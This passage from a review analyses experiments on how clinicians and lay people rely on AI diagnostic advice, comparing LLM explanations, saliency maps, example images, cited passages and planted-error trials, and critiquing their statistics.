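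The 623 lay participants each judged whether the moles in 12 images were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Without its help, participants were right 69.7% of the time. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, once they saw the AI's diagnosis.

| Shown with the diagnosis | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
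| Nothing else | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Saliency map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| LLM explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. This would be expected if the displays changed how much people relied on the AI but not how well they judged its advice. Wrong advice lowered accuracy more with LLM text than with the diagnosis alone, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.035). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between displays.

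Adding the text to the diagnosis raised participants' accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. With effects of that size, the text improves average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. This AI was right 83% of the time, so the text helped on average, though participants would have been more accurate still if they had always copied the AI.

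The explanations were persuasive partly because the researchers had a separate image classifier choose the diagnosis and then made GPT-4V justify it, right or wrong. In one case the classifier mistook an atypical but harmless mole for a melanoma. GPT-4V wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half", one of the warning signs participants had learned in a tutorial. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely contained invented features. More often they described features that were only partly present or hard to make out, and a lay reader could not tell that these were weak evidence.

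Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, participants did 11.7 points better with text than with saliency maps and 9.2 points better than with similar images. They accepted the correct advice despite the poor text, much as participants in the chest X-ray study did. When the AI was wrong, the text also made participants' confidence less predictive of whether their answers were correct.

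A different prompt might have produced less persuasive text. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone, and they did not test one that asked for evidence both for and against the diagnosis.

### Primary care physicians and harder cases

The 153 primary care physicians in the study had a much harder task. They looked at 12 images of skin conditions, without patient histories, and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each. Most images showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and a lymphoma of the skin. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

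Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases. The AI raised this by about 21 points. The gain was largest when physicians saw only the AI's diagnosis (25.8 points) and smallest when they also saw an explanation written by a language model (17.7 points). Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction". This is true of the averages, but the difference was not statistically significant, as Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) points out. The 95% confidence interval runs from 21 points worse with the explanation to 4 points better.

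Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy with any display, which Xu and colleagues interpret as resilience. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a later account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, Xu explains that experts can test an explanation against what they already know. A less experienced user may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

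This is plausible, but the physicians had very little accuracy to lose. Each saw about 2.5 wrong AI diagnoses on average. If their accuracy on those cases was 11.5%, as it was on the rest, the 153 physicians had about 44 correct answers to give up (153 × 2.5 × 0.115), or 11 per display. The real number was smaller, because only some of them answered alone before seeing the AI's diagnosis. Accuracy also doesn't change when a physician replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, although that is over-reliance too.

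A comparison with 320 medical students provides better evidence that expertise protects people. The students did the same task and relied more on the AI than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers also classed more of the students as "deferential", meaning that they never answered correctly when the AI was wrong. This measure is less convincing because it mixes deference with lack of knowledge. A physician who ignored the AI, had an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each case correctly and saw two wrong AI diagnoses would count as deferential 78% of the time (0.885²). The definition therefore partly explains why deferential participants had been less accurate to begin with.

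### Physicians' confidence with LLM explanations

The LLM explanations clearly helped in one respect, by making physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was almost zero (0.08) without AI and 0.49 with the explanations, a statistically significant difference. The benefit persisted when the AI was wrong, whereas the other displays made confidence a worse guide in those cases.

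Knowing which diagnoses are uncertain could help a primary care physician even if accuracy doesn't improve, because the physician can refer those patients to a dermatologist and treat the others. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the LLM's text and so thought harder about each case, but did not test this.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. A correlation of 0.49 with the reported p-value of 0.010 implies about 26 data points, which would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.74. A larger study would be worthwhile, particularly one that also measures whether physicians refer the right patients.

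### Three explanation formats for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats for an LLM's explanation of a diagnosis in an experiment with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases, for a total of 2,020 assessments. The cases came from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz, and each consisted of a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

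The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without an LLM. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of these formats:

- A brief answer gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation, in about 63 words.
- A differential diagnosis listed five possible diagnoses, starting with the most likely, with a short reason for each. It averaged 209 words.
- A step-by-step explanation went through the reasoning behind one diagnosis, in about 189 words.

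| | Brief answer | List of five | Step by step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for all five | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no LLM | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Followed GPT-4 when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The last two rows contain ranges because the researchers separated cases with correct explanations from cases with incorrect ones. For the list, "followed" means the radiologist gave GPT-4's first diagnosis.

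Only the step-by-step format was significantly better than no LLM. It was also significantly better than the brief answer, by 7.2 points, and the list of alternative diagnoses, by 9.7. The list was therefore the least helpful format, which is surprising because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop considering others. They also argue that when the reasoning is written out in steps, radiologists can check it and catch mistakes.

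In one of their cases, a 59-year-old woman with melanoma of the eye had pain in an eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket, and signs of cancer in her liver and spine. In the step-by-step format, GPT-4 treated the long blindness as a clue and reached the right diagnosis. In the list format, it put "metastatic carcinoma" first and left out melanoma.

A list of possible diagnoses can mislead radiologists even when it includes the right one. GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, and the right diagnosis was second on its list in three of those seven. Across the seven cases, radiologists still gave GPT-4's wrong first diagnosis at least 63% of the time.

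### Whether the written steps helped radiologists catch mistakes

The eye case also shows that the format changed GPT-4's advice as well as its presentation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of presentation. The step-by-step version was right in one more case than the brief answer. Each case accounts for 5 points of accuracy, so this difference alone could explain up to about 4.5 of the 7.2 points between the formats.

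There is little evidence that radiologists used the steps to catch errors. They followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step explanations (30%) as with brief answers (25 to 31%). When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis through a faulty explanation, 94% followed it, compared with 91% when the explanation was sound. If radiologists had been checking the steps, they should have followed the diagnosis less often when the explanation was faulty. They may instead have recognized the right diagnosis when they saw it.

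The researchers tried to correct for GPT-4's accuracy in two ways. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists' odds of being right were still about 1.7 times as high with steps as with a brief answer. But when the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats, the advantage of steps disappeared, with radiologists right 94.0% of the time with steps and 95.8% with the list.

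The percentages in the second analysis fit just eight of the 20 cases, and accuracy that high suggests that GPT-4 was right in nearly all of them. The analysis therefore provides almost no evidence about wrong advice, the condition under which the list did badly.

Even the comparison for wrong advice has a weakness, because GPT-4's errors were not all on the same cases. It was wrong in five cases with the brief answer, seven with the list and four with steps. Some of the wrong diagnoses in the list may simply have been more believable. There is reasonable evidence that a ranked list encourages over-reliance, but much less that written steps protect against it.

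Radiologists found the formats about equally helpful, although they used them very differently. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups, including those that saw its advice.

### Three physicians who preferred an agentic system

Newer "agentic" systems decide when to use tools such as a web search or a clinical calculator, and some show the user each step in addition to written reasoning. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had three American physicians judge such a system on 315 cases with images. The system was OpenAI's o3 with its tools switched on, and the main comparison was o3 with them switched off.

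The physicians preferred the agentic system's reasoning in 84.1% of cases. In one example, a woman with asthma had a dangerously fast heartbeat. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine, the usual treatment. When it had tools, it searched the guidelines, found that adenosine can trigger severe breathing problems in people with asthma, and recommended verapamil instead. The most common reason for preferring the agentic reasoning was that it cited literature or guidelines (119 of 265 cases). When physicians rejected it, their usual complaint was that it was circular.

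Three reviewers can show what some physicians like and dislike about a system, but not how common those opinions are. If physicians were evenly split between the two systems, three chosen at random would all favour the agentic one an eighth of the time. The reported confidence interval of 80% to 88% reflects the number of cases, so it indicates how these three would judge more cases like these, not what other physicians would prefer. The results contain only one judgement per case, so they don't show whether the three reviewers agreed.

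The physicians also ranked the final answers of three systems by how willing they would be to adopt them. The third system was the older GPT-4o. The agentic system was right in only 34.9% of cases. Physicians ranked its answer first in 95% of the cases where it was right and 24% of those where it was wrong. Yan and colleagues call the 24% over-reliance, but the physicians had to rank one answer first even if all three were wrong, so a first place may have meant only that the other answers seemed worse.

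### Higher accuracy and false reliance with citations

A visible source also mattered most in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, which measured decisions instead of preferences. The researchers built CORA, a RAG system that answers dermatology questions from guidelines and a textbook and shows the passages it used. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and passages, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and decided whether to change their own.

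With CORA, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

The average hides a large difference between answers that seemed well supported and those that didn't:

| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA's answer | No passage seemed to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
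| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. The passages were often about the right disease or drug but didn't establish that CORA's answer was correct. The researchers had hidden the names of the guidelines and textbook, so the effect came from the text itself, or from what physicians thought it showed, and not from the prestige of the source.

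The physicians' trust in supported answers was usually justified. When most of them found a supporting passage, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% on the other questions. Judging the passages was a useful check, but it failed on the minority of wrong answers that came with convincing evidence.

More deference to CORA would have raised average accuracy. In the 219 decisions where only the physician or only CORA was right, CORA was right in 171 (78%), while the physicians finished with the right answer in 141 (64%). CORA was right in 50 of 75 such decisions even when no passage seemed to support its answer. But more deference would also have led physicians to give up more of their own correct answers.

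The experiment can't show that the passages caused physicians to change their minds. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to think the passages supported it, and the researchers did not randomly assign good and bad passages. The experiment also had no group that saw CORA's answers without passages, and no group that just tried each question a second time. The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions, because CORA was seldom wrong. Researchers can collect many more such decisions in trials where they plant errors in the advice.

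### Whether to show the AI's answer first

The physicians using CORA committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, but they still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers when CORA was wrong. Deciding first evidently doesn't prevent over-reliance, though it may reduce it.

Xu and colleagues tested this by randomly varying the order. Some participants diagnosed each image alone and then saw the AI's diagnosis. Others saw the AI's diagnosis from the start, then reconsidered their answer with it hidden. Final accuracy differed between the two orders by 0.5 points for lay people and 2 points for physicians, and neither difference was significant.

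Seeing the AI first seemed to increase deference. The share of lay people who were deferential was 8.4 percentage points higher on average, but the difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with LLM explanations. But the 153 physicians were divided among eight combinations of display and order, or about 19 in each, so the increase amounts to roughly four people. The margin of error for such a comparison is about 30 points. Xu and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they call it "clear evidence" for having clinicians decide first.

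Other research, however, found some benefits from showing clinicians the AI's opinion first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial of LLM-assisted diagnosis, clinicians scored an average of 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they consulted the AI after forming their own opinion, and 85% when they saw its opinion first. The two AI groups did not differ significantly overall, but scores for the final diagnosis and next steps were notably higher with the AI first. Spitzer and colleagues also cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but made little difference afterwards.

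These findings are compatible if early advice has more influence. It would then help more when the AI is right and do more harm when it is wrong, so average scores would be higher with early advice if the AI is usually right. Asking clinicians to decide first also lets a hospital measure how much they rely on the AI.

### Effects with right and wrong advice

These experiments measured different things, so their results are easier to compare in direction than in size.

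| Comparison | Outcome measured | Right advice | Wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM text against diagnosis alone, lay people (Xu and colleagues) | Change in accuracy | 4.8 points better | 6.5 points worse |
| LLM text against diagnosis alone, physicians (Xu and colleagues) | Change in accuracy | Smaller gain across all cases, possibly due to chance | Little change with either, from a very low starting point |
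| Written steps against brief answer (Spitzer and colleagues) | Gave the LLM's diagnosis | 91–94% against 81–90% | 30% against 25–31% |
| List of five against brief answer (Spitzer and colleagues) | Gave the LLM's first diagnosis | 75–88% against 81–90% | 63–80% against 25–31% |
| Passage that seemed supportive against none (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*) | Changed own answer | 77% against 34% corrected a mistake | 65% against 8% gave up a right answer |
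| Agentic system among three systems (Yan and colleagues) | Ranked its answer first | 95% | 24% |

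## Trials of whether clinicians catch wrong AI advice

Researchers can plant errors in an AI's advice to measure how often clinicians catch them. In most such trials, clinicians could check the advice only against their own knowledge and sometimes general reference works, and they missed many of the errors. Few studies have shown clinicians on-screen evidence for a specific recommendation and measured their accuracy. An early one, which used chest X-rays, found little sign that the evidence helped when the AI was wrong.

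### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026, reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations for each case. These were sound for half of the physicians, but for the other half the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

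Using ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician. Everyone could also use "conventional diagnostic resources", which the abstract and registration don't list, so a physician who doubted a recommendation could look it up.

| Score | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
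| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points lower (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points lower (10.0 to 26.6) |

*Trust or Verify?* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2025) used a scoring method set in advance. For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each one, then chose a top diagnosis and up to three next steps. The reasoning score covered all of these, so a physician with the wrong diagnosis could still earn points for ordering a sensible test.

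These averages understate the effect of an error, because ChatGPT's advice was wrong in only half of the second group's cases. If all six cases were equally hard and this group did as well as the first on the three with sound advice, it must have scored about 62% for the top diagnosis on the other three, since the average of 62% and 90.5% is about 76%. That is almost 29 points below the first group. If physicians who never consulted ChatGPT were unaffected, the drop among those who did was about 41 points.

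It is less clear how much of this drop was automation bias, because the trial had no group working without AI. On the flawed cases, physicians received a wrong suggestion and also lost a right one. If physicians would have scored 62% on their own and 90% with sound advice, someone who recognized and ignored every planted error would still have scored 62% on the flawed cases. Clinicians in *From Tool to Teammate* averaged 75% with conventional resources alone. If that applied here, wrong advice would account for about 13 of the 29 points, and the absence of sound advice for the rest. The cases and scoring differed, so this is only a rough guide, but the trial's conclusion that flawed advice caused the whole difference "by inducing automation bias" is too strong.

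Physicians in the trial did much worse when the AI advice contained errors, even though they had AI training and standard medical resources. Ashoo concludes that these made no difference to automation bias, but both groups had them, so the trial can't show what effect the training or the resources had.

Lack of time may be part of the reason, since the physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. In the Stanford test of VeriFact, clinicians took nearly 2.5 minutes to check one statement against a patient's record. At that speed, the physicians in Pakistan could have checked five statements per case, with no time left to write their answers.

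### Junior clinicians and students

A September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* measured error detection more directly by having junior clinicians assess medical information from GPT-4o in simulated encounters. According to Ashoo, they detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. The clinicians were no better at detecting hallucinations when the clinical stakes were higher.

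This is far worse than physicians seem to have done in the *NEJM AI* trial, but the two studies measured different things. A physician can miss a false statement and still reach the right diagnosis, particularly if the statement concerns a minor detail. The detection rate is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, which Ashoo doesn't give. A clinician who flagged 15.8% of all statements at random would, on average, detect 15.8% of the hallucinations.

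If the 15.8% figure reflects what junior clinicians can do, they would add little protection to an automatic checker. The Munich software caught 46% of false facts in the tumour board cases. If a clinician caught 15.8% of the rest, the total would rise to about 55%. The real gain might be smaller, because errors that the software misses may also be harder for people to see.

Medical students appear vulnerable too. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 111 novice students. Misleading AI explanations significantly reduced their diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. The trial may have missed a small benefit from correct explanations. If there is no benefit, adding explanations would lower average accuracy for any AI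 that is sometimes wrong.

*How vulnerable are doctors to unsafe hallucinatory AI suggestions?*, an earlier study, was more reassuring. It observed doctors using a decision support tool in a physical intensive care simulation centre, and concluded that they would stop most unsafe recommendations. Dangerous treatments may be easier to recognize than subtle errors in a diagnosis. Doctors standing beside a simulated patient may also be more alert than those reading a case on a screen. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these factors matters.

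### A nudge to be more careful

The Lahore group also designed a trial of a behavioural nudge, a small change to the display meant to influence decisions without restricting them. The trial, registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences as *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, was to enrol 50 physicians with at least ten hours of training on LLMs. Each would judge six cases with prepared advice from ChatGPT, half of it deliberately wrong. Unlike in the first trial, both groups would see the same errors, so any difference between them would come from the nudge.

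The nudge has two parts. At the top of the advice panel, physicians see how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical datasets, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Below that, a coloured signal appears beside each recommendation. Three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rate their confidence in the recommendation, and their average determines the colour:

- Red means that the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical datasets.
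- Orange means that it is above that accuracy but below 100%.
- Green means that all three models are 100% confident. The usual safety warning stays on the screen.

If ChatGPT's accuracy were 90%, confidence ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and produce a red signal. Ratings of 100%, 95% and 90% would produce an orange one. Oddly, the better ChatGPT does on the datasets, the more confident the three models have to be to avoid a red signal. Confidence in one recommendation and average accuracy on a dataset are different quantities, so comparing them may not separate good advice from bad.

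The signal shows physicians where to look but gives them no evidence to check. They still have to find the error using the same conventional resources as the control group. The signal could also fail in the cases where physicians need it most. An LLM may easily detect an error that a researcher has inserted into otherwise sound advice, but three LLMs could share a mistake that ChatGPT made on its own. Physicians would then see a wrong recommendation with an orange or even a green signal.

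The registration contains no results. Its main outcome is an average score over all six cases, which would not by itself separate the nudge's effects with right and wrong advice. Suppose the nudge led physicians to reject 20 percentage points more of the wrong recommendations and 10 points more of the right ones, and that each added rejection of wrong advice prevented a mistake and each added rejection of right advice caused one. Accuracy would rise by 5 points if half of the advice was wrong, but fall by 7 points if the AI was right 90% of the time. Under these assumptions, the nudge would improve accuracy only if the AI was right less than two-thirds of the time.

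Red signals would also be less informative in practice. If they appeared beside 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, 89% of the red signals in the trial would mark real errors. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, only 47% would. Physicians who saw that many false alarms might start to ignore the signals.

### Information about how a model was tested

A developer can tell physicians how well a model performs and which patients' data it was trained on, instead of warning them about individual recommendations. Hussain and colleagues tested this in their multiple myeloma experiment and found that physicians largely could not explain validation information they had just used. Physicians' responses to the information were more mixed than that finding suggests.

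*Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Multiple Myeloma Management* (Lam, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reported the first results from 32 physicians. They were internal medicine residents and cancer or blood specialists, nearly all still in training. Each physician chose between a "red" and a "blue" treatment for 12 versions of a 62-year-old male patient that differed in fitness, kidney disease, genetic risk and lung disease.

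For every version, a simulated clinical trial showed that patients on the red treatment survived longer without their cancer worsening, and that side effects were similar. The physicians first saw only the trial results and whether the patient would have qualified for the trial. They then saw a model's predictions for the individual patient. After that, they learned how the model had performed on outside data and whether its training data included similar patients. They chose a treatment at every stage.

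When the model predicted no survival benefit from red, most physicians switched to blue before learning anything about its quality:

| Patient qualified for the trial | Training data included similar patients | Model's prediction for red | Switched to blue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | No survival benefit | 66% |
| Yes | Yes | No survival benefit, worse side effects | 88% |
| No | Yes | No survival benefit | 56% |
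| No | Yes | No survival benefit, worse side effects | 72% |
| No | No | No survival benefit | 72% |

The last row shows the most worrying result. After 23 of the 32 physicians had switched, they all learned that the model had not been trained on patients like this one. Their confidence fell, but only three changed their choice. One physician later called the information "a disclaimer and not a big deal since it had good performance". Another had more confidence in the model because it was "being honest about it".

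Physicians sensibly rated the model as more reliable when told that its training data included similar patients, and less reliable when told that it didn't. This information sometimes changed their decisions too. In one version of the case, the model predicted no survival benefit from red but worse side effects from blue, and nine physicians changed treatment after learning that the training data didn't cover the patient.

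In three versions, the physicians also read about a replication experiment, which used records of similar patients to test whether the model could reproduce the clinical trial's results. Their confidence and reliability ratings rose when the replication succeeded and fell when it failed, but these changes were statistically significant in only one version. Twenty of the 32 physicians were unsure or wrong when asked to describe the procedure.

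This finding is less damning than it sounds, because doctors act on blood tests without knowing the chemistry behind them, and someone can understand that a replication failed without knowing how the replication was done. But physicians who don't understand a test can't judge whether it was the right one. For example, a model that reproduces the average result of a clinical trial could still be wrong about a patient with kidney disease whom the trial would have excluded.

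The experiment shows that information about a model can change physicians' opinions of the model much more than their decisions, especially when they receive it after accepting the model's advice. It can't show how often the physicians made the wrong choice, because the treatments and data were invented and neither choice was correct. Switching could be reasonable when a model's training data included many similar patients. The display also labelled the trial results "Population Level" and the predictions "Patient Level", which may have made the model seem more relevant.

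Hussain and colleagues suggest having clinicians review this information before they see a prediction. Asking clinicians to explain their decisions aloud might also help. In the interviews, six physicians talked through the case in the last row of the table with a researcher present. All initially followed the model, but they tended to return to the treatment supported by the trial once they learned about the training data. Having to explain themselves may have made them take the information more seriously, though they may also have behaved differently because someone was watching.

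### Example images to compare with the patient's X-ray

In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) tested an interface designed to let clinicians check whether a patient has the disease the AI suggests. A warning or a description of the model doesn't allow this check. When the AI suggests a diagnosis, the software finds four X-rays in which physicians have confirmed that diagnosis and shows them beside the patient's. The two factors are the software's search for correct examples and the clinician's judgement of whether the patient's X-ray matches them.

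If the AI suggests a pneumothorax, in which air has escaped into the space around a lung, the examples would remind the reader what the edge of a collapsed lung looks like. The reader could then look for one in the patient's X-ray. Unlike GPT-4V's explanations in Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiment, the examples contain no argument that this patient has a pneumothorax.

Of the 69 physicians, 25 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal medicine, anaesthesiology, surgery or emergency medicine. Each judged 12 X-rays, choosing from 14 possible answers. They saw three X-rays with each of four displays: no AI, the AI's diagnosis alone, the diagnosis with an optional saliency map, and the diagnosis with the four examples. The AI was correct for two-thirds of the images, and the last column of the table below combines the results for right and wrong advice in that proportion.

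| Display | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |
| AI diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and saliency map | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and example images | 69% | 27% | 55% |

Solomon and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 70% with example images, but this covers only images on which the AI was right. Accuracy across all images was about 55%, lower than the 67% physicians would have scored by copying the AI every time.

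Compared with the diagnosis alone, the examples raised accuracy by 5 percentage points when the AI was right and made no difference when it was wrong. The 5-point increase could easily be due to chance. Each display received about 138 judgements when the advice was right and about 69 when it was wrong, so the margins of error on the differences were roughly 11 and 15 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 27% to 37% with wrong advice, a trial would need about 340 wrong-advice judgements per display, five times as many as this one had.

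Wrong advice didn't make physicians less accurate than they were without AI. Solomon and colleagues interpret this as physicians falling back on their own expertise. That may be true, but their accuracy couldn't have fallen much, as with the primary care physicians in the dermatology experiment. Without AI, they were right about only 24% of these images, which were evidently harder for people as well as for the AI.

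The examples may also have had a benefit that accuracy didn't measure. A physician who compares the images and sees that the patient doesn't have a pneumothorax has caught the AI's mistake, but still has to find the right diagnosis among the other 13 options without help from the examples. A better measure of whether checking worked would be how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis with each display.

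Results for smaller groups seem to favour the examples but are even less certain. When the AI was right, radiologists scored about 65% with examples, 60% with the diagnosis alone and 50% with saliency maps. With about 50 judgements per display, the margin of error for these differences is around 19 points. Among physicians' low-confidence answers, about 30% were right with examples, 15% with the diagnosis alone and 10% with saliency maps. But physicians rated their confidence after seeing the display, so the display may have affected which answers were in this group. If examples made physicians less confident in some correct answers, accuracy in the low-confidence group would rise even if they answered no more questions correctly.

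Example images may also carry a risk. In the dermatology experiment, wrong advice hurt lay people's performance slightly more when it came with similar images. In both experiments, the images illustrated only the AI's own diagnosis, so readers had no examples of the alternative to compare. A reader looking for a resemblance may find one, particularly when two diseases look alike.

### Later tests with evidence on the screen

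The 2024 X-ray experiment was a small, early test of letting physicians check a diagnosis for themselves. The closest later test with clinicians is the CORA experiment, which required physicians to judge whether each passage supported the AI's answer. They therefore had to engage with the evidence to some extent, which Solomon and colleagues' interface did not require. Checking seemed to help physicians catch a wrong answer when the evidence for it looked weak, but not when it looked convincing.

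The CORA experiment had no comparison group without passages. Kim and colleagues compared answers with and without sources and found that sources alone helped lay people tell right answers from wrong ones. Clinicians know more and have less time, so the effect could be larger or smaller for them.

The Munich trial had enough clinicians to test whether the display affects how often they follow wrong advice, but its main result concerns trust ratings. If its 356 clinicians had been split evenly between two displays and each had judged three recommendations with planted errors, each display would have had 534 such judgements. That would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 8 percentage points between the displays, or a somewhat larger difference after allowing for the similarity among each clinician's answers.

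## Why textual explanations add little, and when they add more

In these experiments, text often made people readier to agree with an AI but seldom made them better at telling its right advice from its wrong advice. Fok and Weld offer a general reason, in an argument with three premises:

1. An explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it helps them verify the advice, meaning work out whether it is correct.
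2. Most explanations don't do this, because they describe how the AI reached its answer.
3. Many tasks allow no quick check, whatever the explanation.

If all three are true, explanations will rarely help. Fok and Weld count an explanation as helpful only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, a demanding standard they call complementary performance.

Their model case is a maze in which the AI claims that there is a way through and draws the path. Finding a path takes a long time, but anyone can follow a drawn one and see whether it crosses a wall. Without the drawing, a person has to solve the maze, trust the AI blindly or ignore it. This check can confirm the AI's claim but can't refute it, since a path that crosses a wall doesn't rule out another route.

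A small change to the question can make the same explanation useless. Suppose the maze has three exits, and the AI names the nearest one and draws the route to it. The reader can see that the route is valid but not whether another exit is nearer. Fok and Weld predict that this drawing would not help, but that drawings of the shortest routes to all three exits would. Similarly, a paragraph that defends one treatment without comparing it to the alternatives doesn't let a clinician check whether another treatment would be better.

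Text can allow verification too. For example, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to verify where Albert Einstein was born. But highlights may mislead someone judging whether a film review is positive. In Fok and Weld's example, the AI highlights praise for the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where it did, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three did, but people did as well with just the AI's answer and its confidence. Seven of the 29 results involved written reasons, including four of the five where people could verify the answer, so the content of an explanation seems to matter more than whether it is in words. But Fok and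 Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after the results had been published, so the pattern may be less clear-cut than it looks. The only clinical result, on sepsis treatment, showed no gain.

### A drug dose, a guideline-based treatment and a prognosis

Some drug doses are easy to check. Suppose a label specifies 5 mg per kilogram, the patient weighs 70 kg, and the software recommends 530 mg. If the display shows the rule and the weight, the clinician can see in seconds that the dose should be 350 mg. A paragraph about balancing benefit against toxicity wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it would fit either dose. The check gets harder if the dose also depends on kidney function or other drugs, because the clinician has to know that these matter.

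Treatments based on guidelines are harder to verify. In the invented prostate cancer case, one sentence was enough to show that six months of hormone therapy was too short. But a guideline may list several acceptable treatments, which makes the problem similar to the maze with three exits.

For many questions, the software may not find a suitable passage to display. CORA, the dermatology system in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, searches up to three times for enough evidence to answer a question. It classified the evidence as sufficient for 45.5% of 4,855 multiple-choice questions and 43.8% of 998 questions based on recent case reports. A larger library or a better search might raise these figures.

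A clinician has almost no way to check a prognosis. If the software gives a patient a 70% chance of surviving five years, the clinician can confirm the test results that went into the prediction but not the prediction itself. The patient's outcome won't show whether the prediction was right either, since a patient who dies within five years may have been among the 30%. The clinician can check only the model's record, by seeing whether about 70% of patients given this prediction survived five years. Fok and Weld make the same point about any outcome that depends partly on chance.

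### What a check costs

Even when a check is possible, it may not be worth the effort. It pays only if

chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × loss avoided > effort of checking

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the advice is wrong 10% of the time, a check catches 80% of errors, and avoiding an error is worth 60 minutes of the clinician's time. The check is then worth at most 0.10 × 0.80 × 60 = 4.8 minutes. That is enough time to read a passage on the screen, but not to search a 100-page guideline. In a claim-by-claim display, it is enough to read one highlighted sentence from each passage, but not every passage in full.

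Changing the numbers changes the limit considerably:

| Situation | Advice wrong | Errors the check catches | Loss avoided | Longest worthwhile check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passage on the screen | 10% | 80% | 60 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| Persuasive paragraph that exposes few errors | 10% | 10% | 60 minutes | 36 seconds |
| Passage, with a more accurate AI | 2% | 80% | 60 minutes | 58 seconds |
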